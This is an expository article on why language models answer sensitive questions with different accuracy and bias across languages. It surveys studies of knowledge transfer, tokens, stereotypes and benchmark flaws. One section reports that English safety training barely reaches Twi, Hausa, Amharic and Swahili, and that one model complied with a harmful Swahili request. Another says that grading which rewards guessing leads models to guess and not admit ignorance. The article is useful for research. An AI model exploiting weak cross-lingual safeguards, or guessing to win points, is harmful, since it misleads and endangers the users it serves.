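# Bias and factual error across languages in language models' answers to sensitive questions

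## What counts as a biased or wrong answer, and how to compare languages

A language model is a computer program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large collection of text and uses them to write replies to what people type. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on these models, and people use them in dozens of languages. Some of the questions people ask are sensitive because they concern politics, history, conflict, elections, religion, health, identity or a named person, and a wrong or slanted answer can do harm. The same model may answer such a question accurately in one language and wrongly, or with a slant, in another.

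The language gap is the difference in error or bias between two languages when the same model answers the same questions. Recent products still have one. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, written for the non-profit Institute for Strategic Dialogue, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) put common voter questions about ten US states to six leading models. They graded 71% of the English answers accurate and complete, compared with 55% of the Spanish ones. What these figures show depends on what the graders counted as a failure and whether the answers should have been the same in both languages. When the test is repeated on a newer model, whether the gap has narrowed also depends on how it is calculated.

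### How developers make a model and put it to use

Developers make a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from billions or trillions of examples. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result, called a base model, contains a great deal of information but does not reliably follow instructions or decline dangerous requests.

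Post-training adds those habits. Developers train the base model further on chosen examples, and they often have people rate its answers, then train it to give more answers like the ones people preferred.

A language model normally uses one set of parameters for every language, but its training text is divided very unequally among them. Llama 3, a model family from Meta, was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Wang and Suresh (2026) point out in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* that only about 8% of these came from text in languages other than English. That leaves about 1.2 trillion tokens for all the other languages together. English is less dominant on the web. According to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*, it accounts for 49.5% of sites in August 2026, compared with 6.0% for Spanish and 5.9%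 for German. Sites and tokens are different units, but the contrast suggests that developers' choice of text adds to the imbalance already on the web.

Many developers draw on Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Common Crawl acknowledges that its data "has always been biased towards English content". Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026) report in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* that Spanish made up 4.47% of one 2026 crawl, Indonesian 1.01% and Persian 0.88%. Researchers call a language high-resource if much text is available for training and low-resource if little is. The border between the two is a convention. Resck and colleagues set it at 1% of Common Crawl but still placed Indonesian among the lower-resource languages because its share is much closer to Persian's than to Spanish's.

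A model such as GPT-5 is one part of a system such as ChatGPT, in which OpenAI combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates release, which gives other people access to a model, from deployment, which puts a finished system into use. Some developers release research-only models, which they say, in the licence or in a public statement, are meant for study or development and not for the general public.

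The label describes an intention but doesn't change the model's parameters. If the model is also open-weight, meaning that others can download, run and alter its parameters, the developer cannot recall the copies. Anyone with modest skills could then add a chat interface, and visitors might have no way of telling whether it has the filters that a commercial product would have.

### Four faults

A factual error is a statement that contradicts the established record. The model may have invented it, learned something that is now out of date, or repeated a false source. Suppose someone asks in Hungarian when Swiss women gained the vote in federal elections, and the model answers 1959. Switzerland's male voters rejected the proposal that year and accepted it in 1971. The Hungarian answer is therefore a factual error, and if the same model answers 1971 in English, it is also part of a language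 gap.

Social bias is a tendency to judge or describe people by a stereotype of their group. For example, a landlord might ask in Romanian for advice on two applicants with the same income and references, and the reply might recommend a larger deposit for the one with a typically Roma surname. Scholars distinguish representational harm, which is depicting a group unfavourably, from allocational harm, which is distributing money, housing or jobs unfairly. If the landlord follows the advice, the representational harm leads to an allocational one. *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee, 2025), a review of 106 papers, found that research outside English had studied only representational harm. It also stresses that stereotypes depend on culture, so a test translated from American English may contain nothing about caste.

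Political slant, a tendency to favour one side, government or ideology, is harder to catch because every sentence may be true. Suppose there is a dam on a river that two countries share. A model describes the electricity and jobs when asked in the upstream country's language, but the dried-out farmland when asked in the downstream country's language. Both answers would pass a fact-check. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) covers this case under asymmetric coverage, and notes that bias may appear "even when individual facts are correct". It also lists opinions that a model presents as its own, language that amplifies the user's slant or dismisses the user's view, and unjustified refusals to discuss politics as forms of bias.

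Refusal and omission deserve separate treatment. Suppose people ask a model about a retired general in three languages. The English answer covers his army reforms and his conviction for ordering the killing of prisoners. In Dutch, the model declines to discuss him, and in Portuguese it describes only the reforms. Portuguese readers have no reason to look elsewhere, because their answer, unlike the Dutch refusal, gives no sign that anything is missing.

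Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, call refusal hard censorship and omission soft censorship. They also sort refusals by probable origin. An error message or a phrase repeated word for word suggests a filter outside the model, while a refusal in varying words suggests post-training. The word "censorship" implies a motive, and Noels and colleagues concede that outsiders often cannot establish one. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) reserves the word for refusals tied to the suppression of politically sensitive content, and uses "refusal" for any declined answer, whatever the reason. "Refusal" and "omission" are the safer terms where nobody has shown intent.

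Omissions are also hard to measure, because a grader has to decide what the answer should have contained. Noels and colleagues count an omission when a model leaves out a point that most of the models they tested do mention. This is practical, but it cannot detect anything that nearly all models leave out. de la Fuente and colleagues instead used official sources to write a full answer to each ordinary voter question before grading. They used separate codes for answers that were inaccurate, outdated or incomplete, and for refusals. An "incomplete" answer has the central fact right but could still cause someone to lose their vote, for instance by leaving out a required step. The gap between their 71% and 55% therefore includes omissions as well as false statements.

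### When answers ought to differ

Some differences between languages are correct. The ambulance number is 112 in Lisbon, 192 in São Paulo and 911 in Newark, and people in all three cities might ask for it in Portuguese. In one test in *Project Riley* (2025), a chatbot without reference documents told someone in Portugal to call 911 or another local number and never named 112, but it did name 112 when it had the documents. *Between Help and Harm* (2025), on mental health crises, recommends fitting a chatbot's answer to the user's age, geography and cultural background. Tax, employment and voting rules also vary by location.

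In such cases, the answer should depend on where the user is, and language is weak evidence of that. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) observe in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* that a medical question in Spanish could come from a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. Wang and Suresh make the same point about law: immigrants and foreign students often write in the language they find most comfortable, which may have nothing to do with the laws that apply to them. They argue that when the location is missing, a system should ask for it or state at the start which country's rules it is assuming. They admit that frequent questions back to the user are tiresome and that answers covering several countries are long.

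One test is to change only the language of a question while keeping the person and place fixed. If the substance of the answer also changes, at least one version is biased or wrong. English and Spanish speakers in Arizona vote under the same law, so giving them different deadlines or identity document requirements cannot count as adaptation. Resck and colleagues give a cultural example in which a model told that its user is British names Shakespeare when asked about literature in English and Cervantes when asked in Spanish. Tone, length and background explanation may still vary, because a reader in one country may need an introduction that a reader in another does not.

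The test is harder to apply in medicine. A drug works the same way in the body in every country, but medical guidelines differ, even where doctors can read the same research. According to Bui and colleagues, the American guideline for osteoporosis combines bone density with a risk calculator of about ten variables, while German-speaking countries use a tool with around fifty more. Most multilingual medical tests don't account for these differences. Their makers translate the questions together with the answer key and score any departure from the key as an error. Bui and colleagues cite a case in which a grading scheme marked down dietary advice written for India because it did not match a list of fish sold in the United States.

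They also asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States whether models should answer medical questions alike in every language. Anthropologists favoured adapting the answers, while medical professionals and language-technology researchers were divided. Nobody has yet tested which approach serves patients better, so for some health questions we don't know whether a difference between languages is a fault. But if answers give different dates for a massacre or different results for an election, at least one of them is wrong.

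Testers who want to avoid writing an answer key sometimes measure cross-lingual consistency, which is how often a model gives the same answer to the same question in different languages, whether or not the answer is right. This is a poor substitute for accuracy, because a model that gives the same false answer in every language is perfectly consistent. Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee consistency either. Resck and colleagues imagine a model that scores 60% in each of two languages but never fails on the same question in both. Out of 100 questions, it would be right in both languages on only 20.

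### Has the harm fallen, or the inequality?

A capability gain, meaning a rise in a model's general performance, can come about in different ways. Developers can build a larger model, with more parameters. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (Jain and Chopra, 2026), for example, compares 8-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter versions of Aya, a multilingual model from the Canadian company Cohere. Developers can also release a newer model, but it may differ from the old one in size, training text, post-training and much else, so comparing the two cannot show which change mattered. Or they can train an existing model further in particular languages, as the Indian company Sarvam did with a French model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since early 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation while the model answers,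 and less from size alone. A model's average score can also rise without any improvement in a given language.

Jain and Chopra hold that people should get answers of similar quality whichever language they use. This is a standard of equality, so a model can make fewer errors without clearly coming closer to meeting it. The figures in this table are hypothetical.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
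| Wrong answers in English | 10% | 2% |
| Wrong answers in Language B | 30% | 10% |
| Gap between the error rates | 20 points | 8 points |
| Language B's error rate divided by English's | 3 | 5 |
| Language B's rate of correct answers divided by English's | 0.78 | 0.92 |

Speakers of Language B now receive 10 wrong answers in every 100, down from 30, so the harm to them has fallen. Whether the inequality has fallen depends on the measure. The gap between Language B and English shrank from 20 percentage points to 8, but a speaker of Language B used to be three times as likely as an English speaker to receive a wrong answer and is now five times as likely. The ratio rose because English errors fell by four-fifths and Language B's by only two-thirds. To keep the ratio at 3, Language B's error rate would have had to fall to 6%.

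This pattern is familiar to public health researchers. Moonesinghe and Beckles (2015), in *Measuring health disparities*, report that infant mortality in the United States fell among both Black and White children between 1950 and 1988. The gap narrowed from 17.1 to 9.1 deaths per 1,000 births, but the ratio of the Black rate to the White rate rose from 1.64 to 2.07. They regard a narrower gap with a higher ratio as some progress towards reducing a disparity, but not enough to reduce it in relative terms.

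Ratios also depend on whether one counts wrong answers or correct ones, a problem that *Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses* describes for people with and without a disease. In the table, the ratio of wrong answers moves away from equality while the ratio of correct answers moves towards it, although the data are the same. The overall level also limits how large a ratio can be. If half of all English answers were wrong, no other language could have an error rate more than twice as high. *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities* therefore advises reading both differences and ratios alongside the overall level. For language models, this means stating the error rate in each language first. Scores for political slant need even more caution. On OpenAI's scale from 0 to 1, even the example answers written to illustrate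 objectivity do not score zero, so it would mean little to call one language's answers "twice as slanted" as another's.

A lower error rate also does not guarantee fewer wrong answers in total. If speakers of Language B asked the old model 1,000 questions a day and it got 30% wrong, they received 300 wrong answers a day. If the new model gets only 10% wrong but the improvement attracts more users, who together ask 4,000 questions a day, they receive 400 wrong answers a day.

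## Why answers depend on the language asked, and why greater capability need not fix them

A fact that a model learned from English text is often missing from its Arabic answers, even though the model uses the same parameters for every language. Researchers have traced part of the problem to pretraining and part to what developers do afterwards.

### Facts that stay in one language

It is hard to tell in which language a model learned a real fact, because nobody can count how often the fact occurs in trillions of words of training text. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, avoided this problem by inventing 2,048 facts, for example that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They trained models from scratch on text split evenly between two languages and mixed in documents that stated the invented facts. Some facts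 appeared in only one language and others in both, up to 1,000 times in each. They then tested what the models had learned with multiple-choice questions in both languages.

From the results, the researchers estimated how much each extra document helped. For a question in Arabic, let a be the accuracy gained from one more Arabic document about the fact, and e the accuracy gained from one more English document. The score is 100 × e/a. A score of 100% means an English document helps as much as an Arabic one, and 0% means it doesn't help at all. Averaged over both directions, the score for English and Arabic was 0.9% in a model with 360 million parameters. At that rate, it would take more than a hundred documents in the other language to match one in the language of the question. English and Russian scored 1.9%. A model with 7 billion parameters reached 5.9% for English and Arabic, or about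 17 documents to match one. That model is still small by current standards, and the facts tested were simple.

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, removed real facts from the training text instead of adding facts to it. They took a model that had learned English and trained it further on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. To test whether the model could carry over a fact from English, such as that Albert Einstein died in Princeton, they deleted every Persian sentence that named Einstein. They did the same for the subjects of all 500 test facts, then asked the model to pick the right answer from five plausible options.

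With the full Persian text, the model chose the correct answer in Persian 46.6% of the time. Deleting the relevant text lowered this to 32.4%, not far above the 26.0% of a model with no Persian training. Deleting a similar amount of unrelated text did not lower accuracy, so the loss came from the missing facts rather than the smaller collection. Some knowledge did carry over from English, since the model was right in Persian on 39.9% of the facts it knew in English, compared with 24.4% of those it got wrong in English.

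How much knowledge transferred between the languages depended on how often the subject appeared in English. Knowledge about subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions hardly transferred at all, while transfer succeeded around 50% of the time for subjects with between 100,000 and 10 million. Subjects from the Persian-speaking world had a median of 284 English mentions, compared with 196,000 for internationally known ones. Many sensitive questions concern a local politician or a conflict that foreign writers seldom mention, so the knowledge needed to answer them may transfer poorly. However, Oji and colleagues tested only one pair of languages and used small models, with 572 million parameters.

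A model can give a wrong answer even when it has stored the relevant fact. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, gave 13 models the beginning of a Wikipedia passage and tested whether they could supply the next fact. They then asked for the same fact in ordinary questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could supply 95–98% of the facts in the first test, but without reasoning first they failed to recall 25–33% in the second. The second test was demanding, since a model had to answer four differently worded questions about each fact, including two that reversed it. When allowed to reason before answering, the models recalled 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly.

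Calderon and colleagues found that the models they tested had stored little-known facts almost as often as popular ones, but their recall of the little-known facts was often more than 25 percentage points lower. Recall also got worse as a question's wording differed more from the wording of the fact in the training text. The study did not compare languages, but a question in another language differs from that wording about as much as possible.

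### Through English and back

A model processes a question in layers, each of which turns long lists of numbers into new ones. Researchers can inspect these lists partway through. In 2024, Wendler and colleagues found that Llama-2, an older Meta model, handled languages other than English through an abstract "concept space" closer to English than to the language of the prompt, according to a summary in *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026). Later work found that factual knowledge stays largely independent of language through much of the network and takes on the language of the answer only in the late layers.

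Very roughly, the model converts the question into shared concepts, finds the fact and converts it into words of the right language. *PolyFact* (2026) summarises research that locates failures in both conversions. Suppose someone asks in Georgian where a Portuguese poet was born, and the model has learned the answer from Portuguese and English texts. It may still answer wrongly because it fails to connect the poet's name in Georgian letters with the person in those texts. Or it may make the connection and find the right town, but then produce the Georgian name of a different one.

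Models seem to have trouble with names across languages. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) reports that models rarely give consistent answers across languages when they fail to map the names in a question into a shared space. This is an association, and a third factor, such as how famous the person is, could cause both the mapping failure and the inconsistency. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026), which is also correlational, uses the geometry of a model's internal representation of a fact in English to predict whether the model will fail to recall it in another language. For Qwen2.5-14B, the predictions beat chance in nine of ten languages, all but Chinese.

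Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, tested the role of names by changing how the models' reasoning began. The models they tested write out their reasoning before they answer, almost always in English, whatever the language of the question. The researchers started this reasoning with the key name as written in the language the fact came from. Averaged over three models, this raised accuracy by 2.1 percentage points when the question and the source used different scripts, but by only 0.5 when they used the same script. The effect is therefore causal but modest. In the largest model, Qwen3-235B, accuracy on questions in a different script rose from 26.0% to 28.6%, compared with nearly 33% on questions in the same script.

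### Shared pieces of words

Bandarkar and colleagues also found that script matters. They compared five models' answers to two sets of questions about local knowledge, controlling for question difficulty and for how well each model could read each language. Models were 12 to 13 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the question was in the same script as the source. Sharing a language family with the source made no significant difference. Bandarkar and colleagues acknowledge that part of the script effect may come from the test itself, because rare names are harder to translate clearly into another script.

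One explanation is that the same name can have different tokens in different languages. A model receives each token as an identification number and learns a separate list of values for it. "Berlin" is spelled the same in German and Indonesian, so both languages can use the same tokens for it, and anything the model learns about the city in one language is attached to tokens that also occur in the other. The Russian name, "Берлин", has different tokens, so the model has to learn from context that both names refer to the same city.

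To test whether separate tokens alone could block the transfer of facts, Gaber and colleagues trained a model on two copies of English. Every token in the second copy had a new number, but the vocabulary, grammar and spelling were the same. The transfer score was −2.6%, which is within measurement error of zero. It was still about zero in a model with 7 billion parameters, and also when both copies contained the same documents. The researchers then forced each pair of matching tokens to share some of their learned values. Sharing 20% of the values raised the score to only 8.6%, but sharing 50% raised it to 82.7%.

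They then replaced each Arabic word with an English dictionary equivalent, keeping the Arabic word order and grammar. This raised the score for English and Arabic from 0.9% to 12.6%, and the same change raised the score for English and Russian from 1.9% to 23.3%. Writing Arabic in Latin letters without translating the words did not raise the score, and a shuffled dictionary achieved only 3.0%. So shared tokens have to match in meaning as well as spelling. *False Friends Are Not Foes* (2025) reports similar results from tests of reading and inference. Models without any shared vocabulary transferred their skills worst for every language pair, and tokens with similar meanings in both languages helped far more than shared tokens in general.

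But 23.3% is still far below 100%, so tokens cannot be the whole explanation. *Alignment without Transfer* (2026) reports that giving a language a fairer share of the vocabulary increased fact sharing for German, French and Arabic, but much less for Chinese. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found some transfer of grammatical mechanisms even between languages with different scripts. Grammar may transfer more easily than facts. In the experiment with two Englishes, the model built a similar internal structure for each copy but did not link the matching words. A model can therefore become fluent in a language without being able to use what it learned from text in another.

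### Safety habits and stereotypes inside the model

Developers do most safety training in English. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, asked whether its effects reach Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They gave harmful and harmless English prompts to several models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and recorded the models' internal numbers at the end of each prompt. They then subtracted the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones, which gives a direction that earlier research has linked to refusal. They calculated the same difference in each African language and measured how much of the English direction it contained. As a percentage, this share is 100 × (s·r)/(r·r), where r is the English difference, s is the difference in the other language, and the dot means multiplying two lists number by number and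 adding the results.

For Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5, the share was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language, and negative in six of them. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. Native speakers had also rewritten the translated prompts with local references and idioms, but this changed the internal direction very little, so unfamiliar cultural wording was probably not the main obstacle. The average probability that a model would begin with a standard refusal phrase was only about 1%. That figure excludes refusals worded differently, and it would also be low for a model producing gibberish, which sometimes happened. But in one case Mistral understood a harmful request in Swahili well enough to comply in fluent Swahili.

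Oppong and colleagues call their evidence correlational. They did not alter the internal direction to see whether refusals would change. They also had no comparison language that had less text than English but had received proper safety training, so it is hard to separate a failure of safety training from poor understanding of the language. Models also break Amharic words into many small tokens, which may distort the measurements. Other researchers have found that the refusal direction is universal across languages that did receive safety training. Both findings could be right, since none of the models Oppong and colleagues studied had explicit safety training in African languages.

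A similar question arises about stereotypes, and some of the evidence there is causal. In an example from Tumurchuluun and colleagues, a grandfather and his grandson try to book a cab by phone, and the text makes clear that the grandson is struggling with the app. Asked who was uncomfortable with the phone, Llama-3.1-8B correctly chose the grandson in English, Spanish and Turkish but chose the grandfather in Dutch.

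The researchers first trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal numbers whether a text ended with the correct answer or the stereotyped one. The classifiers worked best in the middle layers of all three models tested, but the estimated influence on the final answer peaked in the last layer. The classifiers' success is correlational evidence and does not show that a model uses the stereotype in the layer where it can be detected.

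Researchers removed a model's internal features (recurring patterns of activity) one at a time and measured the change in bias in English, Spanish and Dutch. Only 6–18% of the features had a similar effect across the languages. Some removals reduced bias and others increased it, and in two of the four collections of features the average effect was close to zero. These results are causal evidence that the same feature can affect bias differently in different languages, but they do not provide a reliable way to remove stereotypes.

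Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, estimated how much each neuron (a small computing unit within a layer) widened the difference in probability between a stereotyped answer and its alternative, in English, Chinese, German and Filipino. Switching off the neurons that contributed most cut a standard bias score by 85% in Llama, 26% in Olmo and 22% in Gemma. This evidence is also causal, because the researchers changed the models and observed the result.

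The 85% calls for some caution because the score also falls to zero if a model picks at random between the two people in a question, so a damaged model can look fair. Llama's accuracy on general knowledge questions also dropped, from 53% to 43%, while Olmo's fell by only 1.5 percentage points.

Gamboa and colleagues also compared the 500 most influential neurons for each language. Any two languages shared between 6.6% and 30.6% of these neurons. English and Chinese shared the most, while pairs that included Filipino shared few. The researchers suggest that a language's share of the training text affects how a model stores its biases. This evidence is only correlational, and Filipino could look different just because the material used to find its neurons covered only gender and sexuality, while the material for the other languages covered more topics.

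### Why models guess

Poor transfer explains why a model may lack access to a fact in some languages, but not why it then gives a false answer instead of "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a two-part explanation for hallucinations, which it defines as plausible but false statements.

The first part concerns pretraining. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that a model can learn from some examples and apply to others. Birthdays do not, because nothing about a person's name reveals the date. Kalai and colleagues connect the task of producing true statements with the easier task of sorting statements into valid and invalid. Any language model can do the sorting: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. They prove that

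error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − (number of valid answers ÷ number of wrong answers) − calibration error.

The second term is tiny for birthdays because each person has 364 wrong dates. The third term measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and actual frequencies, which pretraining tends to keep small. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones must therefore produce false birthdays.

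The number of factual errors a model makes after pretraining depends on how many of the facts are rare in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in that text, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. When many items appear only once, many others have probably not appeared at all. The result holds even if every training document is true. A finished product can still avoid these errors if the model says "I don't know".

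The theorem treats the training text as a single collection. But if documents in other languages contribute as little to an answer as Gaber and colleagues found, the answer depends mainly on how often a fact appears in the language of the question. The date of a ceasefire might appear on thousands of English pages and only one Lao page. When asked in Lao, the model would answer almost as if it had read the date only once. This inference combines the two studies, and neither team tested it.

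The second part of the explanation is how models are graded. Most tests of language models award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a poor guess has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests will end up with models that guess.

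Their remedy is to deduct points for mistakes and to state the penalty in the question. Suppose a model should answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t. Let p be the probability that its answer is right and c the penalty for a wrong one. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p)c.

Setting this to zero at p = t gives c = t/(1 − t). A threshold of 75% gives a penalty of 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, a threshold of 50% gives 1 point, and a threshold of 90% gives 9 points.

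Suppose the model's best guess at the date of the ceasefire has a 95% chance of being right in English but only a 40% chance in Lao.

| | English | Lao |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score for answering, with no penalty | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Expected score for answering, with a 3-point penalty | 0.80 | −1.40 |
| Score for "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, the model scores best by answering in both languages. Over 100 facts like this one, English speakers would get 5 wrong answers and Lao speakers 60. With the penalty, the model scores best by answering in English and saying in Lao that it doesn't know. Lao speakers would then get no false dates, but they would get no true ones either, so the service would still be unequal. If a newer model raised accuracy in Lao from 40% to 60%, it would still guess under ordinary grading, which has no penalty, and 40 of its 100 Lao answers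 would be wrong.

The rule also depends on a model's confidence being accurate in each language. If a model is 80% confident in a Lao guess that has only a 40% chance of being right, it will calculate an expected score of 0.80 − 0.20 × 3 = 0.20 and answer anyway. Kalai and colleagues show that GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy closely after pretraining but less closely after post-training. Researchers could test their argument across languages by stating the penalty in the prompt. Wrong answers should then fall most, and "I don't know" should become more common, in the languages where a fact is rare.

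### Four more reasons a gap could persist

Some wrong answers come from learning the training text too well, rather than from guessing about facts the model has hardly seen. Pretraining rewards predicting the next word, whether or not the statement is true. The models trained by Gaber and colleagues learned about the bicycles of Cultramive, a company that does not exist, and they learned more the more often it appeared in their training text. If most of the text about a war in some language comes from one government, a model that learns better will reproduce that government's account more closely. Kalai and colleagues note that models repeat errors from their training text, although post-training reduces some common misconceptions. *Innovation* (2026) explains that an earlier theory by Kalai and Vempala defined a fact as something the training documents contain, so repeating propaganda from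 those documents would not count as a hallucination. If this explanation is right, a more capable model should make fewer mistakes about uncontested facts in a language but repeat the dominant version of contested ones more reliably.

Post-training may also hide an association without removing it. Tumurchuluun and colleagues cite work by Bai and others in which models that looked unbiased when tested directly still held biased associations. The models in which Gamboa and colleagues switched off neurons had also already gone through post-training. A model may learn to reject the statement that old people cannot use computers, yet still choose the younger applicant for a technical job. If so, newer models should improve more on direct questions about stereotypes than on tasks that reveal them indirectly. The difference should be largest in languages that post-training barely covered.

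A simpler possibility is that developers tune and test their models mainly in English, so they fix the problems they see there. Jain and Chopra compared two models built on the same version of Mistral Small, using everyday requests for advice. Sarvam's model, tuned for India, gave its better answers in English and Hindi, while Mistral's own version did better in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. Another language model scored the answers in both comparisons, and the two versions may differ in more than the languages used to tune them. But the pattern suggests that answers in a language improve when developers work on that language. If so, gaps should narrow in languages that developers add to their tuning and tests, and persist in comparable languages that they leave out, even when the average score rises.

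Finally, facts change after training. If a minister held office for twelve years and lost it last spring, older articles in the training text will far outnumber those that name the successor. In a language with few news sites, there may be no article about the change. More parameters cannot supply news that the training text lacks. Calderon and colleagues left changeable facts out of their test, so their finding that the leading models had stored 95–98% of the facts does not cover current officeholders or election rules. A new model should correct last year's outdated answers, but some of its own answers will become outdated as facts change. Its errors should cluster around recent changes, especially in languages with little news coverage. Giving it reliable search results in the user's language should remove many of them.

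### The case that scale will close the gap

There are good reasons to expect greater capability to reduce these differences. As Bandarkar and colleagues describe the literature, larger models develop representations that depend less and less on language. A fact learned in one language would then be available in all of them. Li and colleagues concluded in 2024 that this alignment between languages emerges by itself in larger models and that gaps in knowledge narrow with size. In Jain and Chopra's tests, answer quality varied less across languages in the 32-billion-parameter version of Aya than in the 8-billion-parameter version. Because GPT-5 and Gemini 3 already store facts almost completely, the remaining problem also seems to be retrieval, which reasoning and further tuning can improve. Bandarkar and colleagues tuned two models on a few hundred examples of how to work out which name a translated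 question might refer to. This raised the accuracy of one of them, Qwen3-30B, from 18.1% to 18.9%, with a larger gain in non-Latin scripts than in Latin ones.

On this view, the language gap should shrink as models in the same family get larger, even between languages with different scripts. Answers to the same question should also become more consistent without developers having to work on each language separately.

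Gaber and colleagues dispute the evidence for this. They argue that a narrower gap in accuracy does not show that facts are transferring between languages, because a larger model also learns more from each document. Suppose a small model needs 50 Swahili documents to learn a fact and a large one needs only 10. The large model can then give Swahili speakers a fact that appears in 20 Swahili documents, even without any transfer from English, but not a fact that appears in none. In their own experiments, the larger model did better on ordinary English and Arabic, scoring 5.9% against 0.9%, but scale made no difference with the two copies of English. It also didn't help after they replaced the Arabic words with English ones, where both sizes scored about 12.5%. Two model sizes are too few to rule out a change at the scale of today's leading systems.

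The most informative test would ask models of increasing size about facts recorded in only one language, with the questions written in another. If the accuracy gap between languages narrows only for facts that both languages cover, the larger models are probably just learning more from each language separately. If it also narrows for facts recorded in only one, they are transferring knowledge between languages. Political slant would need a further check, because the models' shared representations seem to lie closest to English. As models grow, their answers about a disputed war could become more alike across languages by moving toward the version that dominates English text.

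## Tests of factual accuracy in several languages

Researchers measure how often a model is wrong in each language using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key. Most multilingual benchmarks begin in English, and their makers translate the questions and answers so that every language gets the same test. Global-MMLU, for example, has multiple-choice exam questions in 42 languages. Others, such as MILU, which covers ten Indian languages and English, focus on local knowledge. If each language has its own questions, a lower score in one language may only mean that its questions were harder.

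Asking the same questions in every language makes the comparison fairer but favours subjects known everywhere. In *SWORD*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) drew their facts from Wikidata, a public database of statements such as "Lisbon, capital of, Portugal". They kept only statements whose parts all had names in each of eight languages, which left 2.1 million out of 788 million. A provincial governor or a massacre in a small village would rarely pass that filter. Oji and colleagues found that knowledge about rarely mentioned subjects hardly transfers between languages, so such tests probably understate the accuracy gap between languages on local questions.

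The form of the question also affects the results. Park and colleagues took 500 true statements, made four false versions of each by swapping the subject or the object, and asked five models to label every sentence true or false. Llama 3.1 8B called most Korean sentences true, whatever their content. It accepted 88.4% of the true statements in Korean and 85.4% in German, but when the object had been replaced with a similar one, it rejected only 29.8% of the false statements in Korean, compared with 58.0% in German. Someone who asked it in Korean to check a rumour would probably have been told it was true.

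Mistral Nemo had a similar weakness in Korean and Japanese, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and two Qwen3 models did not. Gemini had an advantage because it had written the test sentences. One of the Qwen3 models has 8 billion parameters, the same as Llama, so size alone cannot explain the difference.

### Gaps that come from the test

Sometimes a model's correct answer is marked wrong because the test itself contains an error. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) re-examined a popular set of 250 school maths problems that had been professionally translated into ten languages. On the original version of the set, GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French.

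More than half of that gap came from punctuation. Two thousand often appeared in French answers as "2.000", which the grading program read as 2. A better program raised the French score by 10 points. The translations also contained mistakes. One question about how many girls were not in the scouts became, in German, a question about how many were. After the researchers corrected the questions, including 22 of the English ones, GPT-5 scored 99.6% in English and 98.4% in French. The largest correction to a single model's score was in Bengali, where Gemma 3 27B rose from 45.2% to 86.4% once the program could read Bengali digits.

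On the repaired test, the smaller models still scored lower in some languages than in English. GPT-5 Nano scored 7.6 points lower in Telugu, and Gemma 3 12B scored 12 points lower in Swahili. For the strongest models, most of the apparent gap came from flaws in the original test. These results don't apply directly to factual questions, because a school maths problem contains all the information needed to solve it. The strongest models also score close to 100%, which leaves little room for a gap.

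Translation also affects scores on medical questions, which do require knowledge. In *HealMed*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) had two bilingual medical experts check each machine-translated medical question. The experts rated the translations above 4.7 out of 5 on average for accuracy, fluency and completeness. Yet when 14 models answered both the original and corrected translations, their scores changed by an average of 4.9 points in Thai, 3.8 in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu, with some rising and others falling. A gap of four or five points on a machine-translated medical test could therefore come entirely from the translation.

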